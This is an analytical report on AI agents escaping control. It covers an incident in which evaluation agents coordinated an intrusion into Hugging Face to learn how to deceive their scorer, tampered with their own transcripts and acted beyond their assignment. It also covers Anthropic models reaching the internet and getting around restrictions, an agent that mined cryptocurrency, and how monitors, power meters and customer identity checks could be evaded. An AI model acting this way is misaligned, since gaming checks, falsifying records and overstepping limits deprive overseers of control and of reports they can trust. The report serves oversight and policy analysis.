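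Two days is still a long time against attackers that work at machine speed, and the agents had spent the weekend moving through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters. The company then changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, a detail that suggests the weekend had slowed it down.

The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. The blocked requests slowed the company down, and the attacking agents ran without these safeguards.

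On 16 July Hugging Face could tell that autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were or which model they used. Victims can block an agent from their own systems without knowing where it runs, but stopping it altogether requires tracing it to the people who control the model. That took another four days after the disclosure, with both companies already investigating.

### What outside investigators found

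OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated on the message board and about 700 that later took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so most never found the board. Those that did sent more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, or about nine a minute.

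The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that a fault in the benchmark made impossible, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. However, they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had got the answer, a check OpenAI had never implemented. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. In its first disclosure, OpenAI said the agents were after the test solutions, which Wijk and colleagues consider the lesser motive.

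This fits METR's report in the spring that agents overstep their limits to finish a hard task or appear to finish it. But the agents cooperated on a scale that the spring assessment had not led one to expect. One agent coordinated the work of hundreds of others, and some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their assignment.

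The attack should have been easier to catch because so many agents took part. If a monitor had a 1% chance of spotting each of the 700 agents, and those chances were independent, it would catch at least one 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰). At 0.1% per agent, it would still catch one about half the time. The chances would not really be independent, because agents that reason alike will get past the same monitor for the same reason. Still, a fairly poor monitor should have been enough if it had covered these runs and someone had acted on what it found.

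The agents' interest in falsifying their own records is more worrying. At least 20% of those studied showed interest in tampering with the transcripts of their actions, and they succeeded at least once in about 7% of transcripts. The cases that Wijk and colleagues saw were small tests, and the agents said they aimed to fool the scorer, not people. But human investigators read the same transcripts as the scorer. The investigators' automated search missed some of the falsified entries, and they cannot rule out having missed others. The agents showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, so monitors that read it have a clear advantage for now.

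OpenAI's staff did not end the attack. A large share of the agents' runs stopped around the start of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. The investigators could not determine why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell, although some agents continued until the company cut them off the next day.

The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. This was far too much material for three people to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for this work. They could not run the main model involved. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could redact non-public information.

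More importantly for detection, they had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of what OpenAI noticed, and when, is OpenAI's own. Hugging Face's disclosure supports the mid-July dates. OpenAI is the only source for May and June, though it is unlikely to have invented the 27 June decision, which reflects poorly on it.

### Reading the agents' reasoning

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it used them mostly to monitor employees' use of coding agents, and much less for research runs such as ExploitGym. It is now extending them to training and evaluation, and aims to cover every run in which a model has tools. It wants to alert staff to concerning activity within 30 minutes, with round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts. It also has a new procedure for pausing the runs involved.

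OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also ran the automatic reviewer from its public products on some of the July runs and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Neither result is a detection rate. To provide one, a company would have to run its monitor on a large set of known misbehaviour and publish how much the monitor missed and how often it raised a false alarm.

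There is good reason to believe OpenAI's claim about this incident, since hundreds of agents were discussing their plans in plain language. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident for weeks, and the next one may look different. The alert of 27 June also reached people, and a page on 9 July would have helped only if whoever received it had stopped the run. For that reason, the part of OpenAI's plan that deserves the most attention is the rule that staff must pause an activity if they cannot show within half an hour that the alarm is false. Neither the monitor nor the rule has a published test against agents that know about it.

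### Anthropic looks back

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own evaluation transcripts. The same day, it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its hacking evaluations. The search eventually found three incidents, involving Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The earliest dated from April, and the incidents had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. As at OpenAI, the agents ran without the monitoring and misuse filters that the company puts on its public models.

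The search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while assembling material to share with METR. The incident had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic took six to eight months to notice it. It might have taken longer without an outside request.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no other comparable case. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four occurred in evaluations built by one outside partner, and suggests that few other developers could search on this scale.

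Monitoring at this scale is hard because incidents are so rare. Four in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. A monitor that wrongly flagged one transcript in a million would produce about 480 false alarms alongside the four real ones, and people could check that many. At the 1.9% rate of Anthropic's first pass, however, about 9 million transcripts would be flagged, which is too many for people to check. Another model therefore has to do most of the reading, and the result depends on how reliable that model is.

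Anthropic's risk report distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which reviews what agents have already done, from measures that block an action. A search through old transcripts is asynchronous, so it cannot block the actions it finds. Since the incidents, Anthropic has added a classifier to its hacking evaluations that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another version that Anthropic built for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic had to adapt this version to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may stop misbehaving, or may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses, and the monitor's output alone would look the same in either case.

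In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed another set of cases. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the impact of all these actions as minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

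A false tip is much less serious than a rogue deployment, but the agent still did something to outsiders that its developer had not authorised, and the developer found out weeks later. Something similar happened outside a company, in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos, which involved fake profiles. Some of the agents in those tests sustained their activity towards real people, so nobody can have stopped it at once.

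Slow detection also weakens incident-reporting laws. The EU already requires companies to report serious incidents, and OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. The Next Web points out that these duties begin only once the company knows about an incident. A company that looks less carefully will therefore have less to report and will look safer to the public. The same article mentions researchers who say that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed.

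METR has collected 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. These researchers would be able to run the models involved and study the training data, neither of which was part of the July investigation.

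### Poor security or a warning

Some security specialists see little new in the Hugging Face intrusion beyond the attacker's speed and autonomy. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends familiar precautions: isolating whatever executes code, giving each account as little access as possible, replacing credentials often, and monitoring the accounts that machines use. A critic could go further and call OpenAI careless, since it gave many agents the same login, let the run continue on 27 June, and restarted the evaluations two days after finding a serious compromise.

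Others think the intrusion reveals something about the agents. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it was "an unprecedented incident" and an important moment for AI safety. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) calls it a warning shot and reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seem ready to acknowledge the implications.

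OpenAI has an interest in presenting the attack as unprecedented rather than as the result of its own carelessness. The record supports much of the case for carelessness. Ordinary precautions would have made the attack harder, and a routine decision to stop the run in June would probably have prevented it. But poor security does not explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack that they recognised as wrong. Stopping the run would not have changed the model either, and the agents did find previously unknown flaws in widely used software. If a company fixes its security but still trains models to pursue a score this persistently, it is relying on those fixes to work every time.

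Whether the episode counts as a rogue deployment depends partly on the definition. OpenAI had launched the agents and knew they were running, but it did not know about their joint project and had not approved it. Either way, the case is a reasonably good test of METR's spring assessment. The clean-up on 5 July, which was not a high-priority effort to shut down the agents, kept them off the internet for two days. A high-priority effort that began on 19 July ended the activity. These results roughly match METR's distinction between a deployment that can survive casual attention and one that can survive a determined response.

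The agents did not sustain their own operation during the incident, because the model ran on OpenAI's hardware throughout. They used other people's accounts to store data and relay traffic, and a computing environment that someone else had rented. Nobody has reported that they copied their model's weights or kept running outside OpenAI after it stopped the evaluations. Agents with a copy of a model elsewhere would have had eight days between the break-in and OpenAI's alert of 19 July. The agents in Air and colleagues' experiment needed at most an hour to make a copy.

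## Identity checks on customers who rent computing power

An agent that cannot steal GPUs has to rent them, and a compute know-your-customer (KYC) rule would require the provider to check who is renting. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024 but seems never to have finished it. It brought a different rule into force in November 2026, which concerns Chinese and other restricted companies that use overseas data centres on a large scale. An agent renting sixteen GPUs under a false name would probably not be checked under either rule.

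### What a seller would have to do

The 2024 proposal came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It was aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains in its preamble that these moves make attackers hard to track, and that foreign resellers of US computing may not record who their customers are.

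The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would require a provider to collect each applicant's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, and to log the IP addresses from which the customer uses the account. The provider would then have to determine whether the applicant is American, taking reasonable care to check any claim that they are. The rest of the rule would not apply to American customers.

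Before opening an account for a foreign applicant, the provider has to reach a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is, using documents, other methods or both. Commerce left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be unduly burdensome. If the customer is a company, the provider also has to identify and verify its beneficial owners, meaning the people who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25% of it.

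A provider needs written procedures for customers it cannot verify, covering when to refuse an account, when to allow restricted use under closer monitoring, and when to close an existing account. It has to keep its records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. It also has to report to Commerce on its checking programme, and whenever it knows that a foreign customer is training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

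Much of what the proposal required would have been new. Companies told Commerce that providers had no standard practice but normally asked for an email address and a payment method. An agent that had both would have met most of what many providers asked for at the time. Under the proposal, a foreign applicant would also have to show that the person named on the form exists and is the one applying.

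The proposal's definitions do not account for AI agents. A beneficial owner must be an individual, which the proposal defines as a natural person. If an agent ran a company that a human had registered, the provider would find a human owner and have no reason to look further.

### Who is renting and what they run

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks identify the customer, but a seller can know who a customer is without knowing whether their work is dangerous, and vice versa. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives an example in which two people type the same request to an AI model, asking it to map a network's exposed services. One is testing a rural hospital's defences and the other belongs to a ransomware gang. The institute notes that nobody could tell them apart without knowing more about the users.

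Cato uses the example to argue against KYC, because it expects the criminal to lie. But the example also shows why a seller might want to verify identities, since the seller can learn so little from the computing work alone. A rogue agent on a rented server would be similarly hard to identify, because its model would be answering requests all day, much like the model behind a company's customer-service chatbot.

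US rules have addressed both who customers are and what they do with the computing power. The 2024 proposal called for identity checks and for reports on large training runs. In May 2025 BIS warned data centres that a licence might be necessary if their chips were used to train AI models for parties from China or other arms-embargoed countries, as Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) describes. Neither the reports nor the warning would cover an agent that only runs a finished model, because it isn't training anything.

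### The American rules so far

The 2024 proposal rested on two executive orders, one from January 2021 on foreign hackers and one from October 2023 on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training but not for the identity checks. The AGORA database of AI policies still lists the Department of Commerce's proposal as not finalised, although its copy of the text dates from March 2025. The department seems to have neither issued a final rule nor formally withdrawn the proposal.

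KYC returned in January 2026 as a condition of selling chips to China. BIS began to review licence applications case by case for chips such as Nvidia's H200, which it had previously presumed it would refuse (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). One condition in the Federal Register is that the buyer uses "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. This may have had little effect so far, because none of the nearly 880,000 chips that Commerce had approved for Chinese buyers had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

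The same month, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled chips as well as shipments of them. Any identity checks would depend on the rules BIS then wrote. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless the Senate acts first.

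Part of its purpose may survive in another bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to put the AI Overwatch Act into the annual defence package. The act includes provisions against Chinese AI firms using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century, so the provisions will probably become law.

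BIS issued an interim final rule without waiting for Congress. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with comments open until 19 January, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, more than a set amount of computing power to companies from restricted countries. These are Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them.

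Know-your-customer (KYC) checks affect whether BIS treats a supplier as "knowing". According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a supplier that claims not to know is expected to have obtained information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

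The data centre itself needs authorisation to start serving restricted companies above the limit with chips it already has, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already serving such companies on a large scale have 90 days, or until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS concluded in 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had itself advocated for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. A court could take that as an admission that BIS lacked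 the authority under existing law.

| Measure | Whom the checks concern | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | Foreign customers of US cloud providers | Proposed, with no sign of a final rule |
| January 2026 chip rule | Remote users of certain chips sold to China | In force, but Nvidia has halted H200 shipments |
| Remote Access Security Act | Depends on the rules BIS would write | Passed the House, not the Senate |
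| AI Overwatch Act | Chinese AI firms using chips overseas | Agreed for the defence package, not yet law |
| November 2026 rule | Large users from restricted countries, in data centres outside the US | In force since 19 November |

Some other countries require more of sellers. In April 2022, India's computer emergency response team ordered cloud providers and data centres to record each customer's validated name and address, ownership, and purpose in hiring the service, and to keep these records for five years after the customer leaves. The order is similar to the 2024 US proposal but doesn't exempt the country's own citizens. China's Cybersecurity Law requires real-name registration for a range of network services, and Chinese cloud companies ask their customers for it.

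European law has concentrated on AI systems and the security of cloud providers rather than on who rents computing power. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulates those who develop, sell and use AI systems, and Britain's network security regulations of 2018 deal with how well cloud providers protect their own systems. Singapore and Malaysia have been investigating whether servers routed through Malaysia went on to other destinations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Their inquiries concern where the hardware goes, and confirming a chip's location does not establish who is renting it.

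### Twelve million TPP

The November rule sets its limit at a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is roughly how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a restricted company crosses the limit with its 758th H100.

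An agent needs far fewer chips. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1 terabyte if each parameter is stored in 8 bits (one byte). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 12.5 of them. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would hold the weights and leave about 280 gigabytes for the model's working memory.

| What runs | H100s | TPP | Share of the limit |
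|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (119 GB) | 2 | 31,664 | 0.3% |
| A trillion parameters at 4 bits (500 GB) | 8 | 126,656 | 1.1% |
| A trillion parameters at 8 bits (1,000 GB) | 16 | 253,312 | 2.1% |
| 47 copies of the 8-bit model | 752 | 11,905,664 | 99.2% |

The first row shows the largest model that copied itself in Air and colleagues' experiment. The limit leaves room for 47 copies of a very large model. WilmerHale's lawyers call it notably low, and for their clients it is, because the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have allowed a customer more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence.

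An agent could also exceed the size limit without triggering the rule, because the limit applies only to companies from restricted countries and an agent has no headquarters. If it rented a thousand GPUs in the name of a Canadian company, the data centre would have no Chinese or Russian customer to declare. A small anonymous deployment therefore falls outside the rule both because of its size and because nobody has connected it to a restricted country. The rule also doesn't cover chips inside the United States, as the National Law Review notes, so an agent renting from an American data centre wouldn't come under it.

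The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to prevent restricted countries from getting around existing controls by renting chips elsewhere. None of this is a flaw in the rule as an export control, and the rule may still help against AI agents indirectly. A large overseas data centre that wants more chips now has a commercial reason to find out who its customers are, and once it has a system for checking them, it might check everyone.

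Small data centres have much less reason to check who their customers are. One with fewer than 758 H100s and no links to other sites cannot exceed the limit, whoever its customers are. It still has to consider an older test, under which BIS says a licence is necessary if a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power.

To catch a single trillion-parameter model, BIS would have to lower the limit to about 250,000 TPP, one forty-eighth of the current figure, and apply it to customers of every nationality. The lower limit would also cover every business that rents enough GPUs to run one large model.

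### Resellers, stand-ins and hijacked accounts

Suppose that a country did require every seller of GPU time to verify every customer. Several kinds of customer would still cause trouble.

Resellers are the easiest to cover in a rule. The 2024 proposal treated American resellers as providers and made US providers responsible for checks by their foreign resellers, though it left out the foreign subsidiaries of US companies. The November rule also covers computing power supplied through intermediaries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may need to know their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule also covers customers who train or provide models for restricted companies.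 A supplier two or three contracts away from the user must still rely mostly on what the companies in between report.

The Megaspeed case shows how slowly an investigation can move, even when the customer is large and well known. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to The Korea Times. Commerce put Megaspeed on its export blacklist on 23 November 2026, as Lau and colleagues report. The company's identity was known throughout, but after two years of investigation it was still disputed what it had done with the chips. An AI agent on a few rented servers would attract far less attention than a major Nvidia customer.

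It is unclear who would have to check customers' identities on small GPU marketplaces, where owners rent out spare machines by the hour. The definition in the 2024 proposal covers any American who offers computing on which customers can run software of their choice, including free trials. That appears to include someone renting out a few GPUs at home. Putting the duty on the marketplace would be more practical, because it handles sign-ups for all the owners. But the proposal would not cover a marketplace based abroad that resells no American computing, and a marketplace that skipped the checks would be the obvious choice for an agent.

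A person who signs up on an agent's behalf passes every identity check, because the documents are real, but the check still leaves investigators a name and address. If the person knows what the agent is doing, the police have someone to arrest, and the deployment isn't rogue by METR's definition, at least at first. Someone who thinks they are renting servers for an ordinary remote employer is a harder problem, because they have no reason to refuse and may have almost nothing useful to tell investigators.

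Identity checks at sign-up cannot catch someone who later hijacks a verified customer's account, so stolen accounts are mostly a matter for cloud providers' abuse detection. The 2024 proposal also required a log of the IP addresses from which customers connect, which could help expose an intruder.

Identity checks on customers don't apply when an agent takes over GPUs without renting them, as the Toronto worm did, or when a person runs an open-weight model on GPUs they already own. Tracking the chips would not change this much, because it could show where a GPU is but not whose model it is running. The Chip Security Act, another bill agreed for the defence package, would require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad, and Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud companies to use software that can locate its processors, according to Eastland.

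### Cost, privacy and whether it would work

The companies that would have to do the checking object mainly to the cost. Commerce estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. In its comments on the 2024 proposal, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centres and domain registrars, contrasted this estimate with a survey of global banks, which spent 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on each review. The coalition also complained that the definitions were vague enough to cover cloud storage and blogging platforms.

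Banks' reviews are a poor guide to the cost of checking a hosting customer, because banks also look for laundered money and have to understand a client's business. But $39 looks low for a foreign company with several layers of owners. The cost matters less for larger purchases. A $39 check would use up most of a year's income from a customer who pays $5 a month to host a website. Sixteen GPUs at an assumed $2 an hour each would bring in about $23,000 a month, so the provider could afford even a $4,500 review if the customer stayed. Cost is therefore a good reason not to apply KYC to the whole internet, but a much weaker reason to exempt large GPU rentals.

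The coalition also argues that a provider cannot find its foreign customers without verifying all of them, because anyone on the internet might be foreign. That seems right, and a rule meant for AI agents would have to cover everyone anyway, because an agent could claim to be American to get the proposal's exemption. Including Americans would require many more innocent people to hand over documents, which is another reason to limit the checks to customers renting a lot of GPUs.

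Cato's privacy objection is to a slightly different rule, one requiring AI companies to track what their customers do with models. Cato warns that attackers could learn from the resulting logs which firms are testing which systems and where the weak points are. It also warns that researchers and journalists would stop asking about security if they thought the government might read their questions. A rule for GPU sellers wouldn't need to require such logs, but sellers would still hold identity documents, payment details and connection records, which thieves would also want. The 2024 proposal required providers to restrict access to these records and suggested encrypting them, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

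Cato also doubts that the checks would be worth the trouble, citing American banks. It says that in a single year, the banks' reporting rules cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the tax authority, or about one for every 100,000 reports. That figure leaves out investigations by other agencies and crimes the checks deterred. Still, it is a reason to be wary of making sellers report everything slightly unusual to the government. Requiring them to refuse customers who cannot prove who they are would generate far fewer reports.

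Both critics think determined people will get around identity checks. The coalition quotes a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded in 2023 that checks on foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" the abuse of American infrastructure. Cato predicts that KYC would "filter for candor, more so than criminality", because people would spread their work over several accounts or providers, or run open-weight models on their own hardware.

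This argument is persuasive for well-resourced hackers, who can attack from almost any cheap server and so have many sellers to choose from. An agent running a very large model needs a group of fast GPUs close together, which fewer companies rent out and which it cannot easily split between many small accounts. These constraints are much weaker if the model fits on one or two GPUs.

An agent could, however, apply to many sellers at once. Suppose each seller wrongly accepts 1% of false applications and their mistakes are independent. An agent that applied to 20 sellers would have an 18% chance of getting at least one account (1 − 0.99²⁰). With 200 sellers, it would have an 87% chance. In practice, sellers that buy their checks from the same company would tend to make the same mistakes, so the agent might fail at all of them or succeed at many. Sellers could reduce this risk by warning each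 other about applications they had refused. The 2024 proposal allowed for this by letting providers share threat information from their records.

On balance, KYC on large GPU rentals looks easier to justify than the broad 2024 version. It would cost less per relevant customer and would not affect most internet users, but it would not address small models, stolen machines or sellers in countries without such a rule. Even Cato accepts KYC in one setting, when an AI company gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems.

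### An AI agent as the applicant

All of this depends on how often an agent would pass the checks, and there is very little evidence on that. The coalition complained in 2024 that Commerce had no substantial evidence that the checks would work even against people. The November rule has been in force for just over two weeks. It would be a poor test in any case, because it requires checks on who owns a company, not on whether a human filled in the form.

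The closest published test is RepliBench, in which 2025 models struggled to pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks. That is encouraging, but late-2026 agents are much more capable. If anyone has tested one on a real GPU seller's sign-up process, the result is not widely known.

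## What cloud providers detect

Cloud providers usually check a customer's identity only once, at sign-up. After that, they can detect abuse only through activity on their own machines and networks, or through complaints. They do catch some abuse this way. In one case, a cloud firewall exposed an AI agent that was mining cryptocurrency during its own training. But most current alarms respond to theft, attacks on other computers or unpaid bills, so an agent that paid for its servers and didn't steal or attack other computers would not trigger them.

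### What a provider can observe

A cloud provider already has each customer's sign-up details, payment history and a list of every machine the customer has rented. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a report on how compute providers could help regulate AI, points out that billing data is enough to roughly classify what customers are doing. A customer who rents thousands of GPUs for two months is probably training a large model, but sixteen GPUs could be used for almost anything.

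A provider can get more detail from counters built into Nvidia's GPUs, which measure how busy the chips are, how much memory is in use, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them and the rest of the computer. It can read these counters every second without slowing the customer's work. It can also see how much data enters and leaves each server and which addresses the server contacts, even when the customer encrypts the data.

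None of this shows the provider what a model is writing. To find out, the provider would have to read its customers' data. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), doing so on the necessary scale would probably not be legally or commercially viable, even with privacy-protecting techniques.

Some customers can also use confidential computing, in which the hardware prevents whoever runs the machine from reading the workload. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that this slows most language-model queries on Nvidia's Hopper chips by less than 7%, and that the slowdown is close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Using confidential computing is not a sign of wrongdoing, since a hospital, for example, has good reasons to want it. The provider still knows how many GPUs the customer rents and can measure how much electricity they draw with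 a meter outside the machine.

Electricity use is a poor measure of how much computation a machine is doing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a machine's power draw as P = rF + P₀, where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ covers everything else, such as cooling. A meter measures only P. Because r depends on the number format the chip uses, among other things, the same reading is consistent with many values of F. For example, if computation draws 300 watts, the machine could be doing 300 trillion operations a second at one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) each, or 600 trillion at half a picojoule each.

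Kimpson and colleagues then measured how much hidden work a power meter could miss on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in the number format its operator had declared. A deceptive schedule hid at least 41%. With the tightest extra restrictions, such as letting the inspector rerun the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%.

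The study is about inspecting a country or company that owns its machines and might tamper with other instruments. A cloud provider is better placed because it controls the hardware and can also read the chips' counters. But even a perfect count of operations would not identify which model performed them.

### Training or inference

Researchers have mostly worked on the narrower problem of recognising when a customer is training a model. Proposed regulations often apply to large training runs, so a regulator would need to know when one was happening. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed reliable detection that protects customers' privacy as an unsolved problem. *Governing Through the Cloud* mentions an early classifier that recognised AI workloads with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but warns that it might do worse on the largest models in a working data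 centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the precision of the numbers in a computation an unreliable way to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). People often assume that training needs higher precision, but developers have trained large models at low precision too.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) report the best result so far in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine of the chips' counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The runs included training, inference, and other work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier labelled 98.2% of the data correctly as training or not training. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training.

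They also tried to fool the classifier, developing 20 families of disguised training over five rounds and retraining it after each round. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they repeatedly left one family out of its training data and then tested it on that family. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs, but only 43% to 87% of unfamiliar disguises from opponents who had studied its previous version.

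Even a perfect classifier would not detect a self-sustaining agent, because it would correctly label the agent's work "not training". The provider would need to know whose model it was and who was using it, and none of the nine counters contains that information.

If a detector for unauthorised agents were as accurate as this one, a provider with 100,000 ordinary GPU customers and one rogue agent would flag about 3,060 innocent customers along with the agent. Rahman and Tajdari's figures are for 30-second stretches of data, and a provider that watched each customer for a week could probably do better. But some innocent workloads would look suspicious all week, and the provider could not cut off thousands of paying customers to stop one agent.

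A provider could look for unusually heavy use. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* discusses this as a way to catch misuse that requires a lot of inference, such as searching code for vulnerabilities, but says it is unclear whether the usage would be unusual enough to stand out. I expect such misuse to become harder to spot as ordinary companies leave agents running all day.

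### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

Ordinary security monitoring has caught an AI agent misusing computing power at least once. *Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes the incident. While the team was training ROME, a model for agents, with reinforcement learning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

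The team first treated this as a conventional security incident, perhaps a misconfigured network rule or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across multiple training runs. The team compared the alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to the model's logs, the agent had started these actions itself.

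Nobody had prompted the agent to mine, and its tasks did not require mining. It diverted GPUs from its own training to do so, and also opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, as a side effect of letting the agent use tools freely. The team does not report when the incident happened, how long it lasted or how much the agent mined, so readers cannot tell how quickly the alerts came. The violations recurred across runs, so the first alert evidently did not end them.

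The firewall detected the mining, but criminals have hijacked cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency for years, and security products look for the traffic it produces. If the agent had used the same GPUs to run a second copy of a model, there might have been no forbidden traffic to flag. The firewall's alerts also did not show that an AI agent was responsible. The team learned this from training logs, which a cloud provider would not normally have for an outside customer.

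### Who notices stolen access

Criminals now steal access to AI models much as they used to steal computing power for cryptocurrency mining. They break into a company's cloud account or steal the key its software uses to call a model, and the company pays for what they use. The security firm Sysdig named this "LLMjacking" in 2024. The best evidence on it is *The Rise of LLMJacking*, which Google Threat Intelligence Group published on 2 November 2026 with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

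Mandiant responded to several such thefts in 2026, at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million before the thieves lost access. One thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second, and left the victim owing nearly $1 million.

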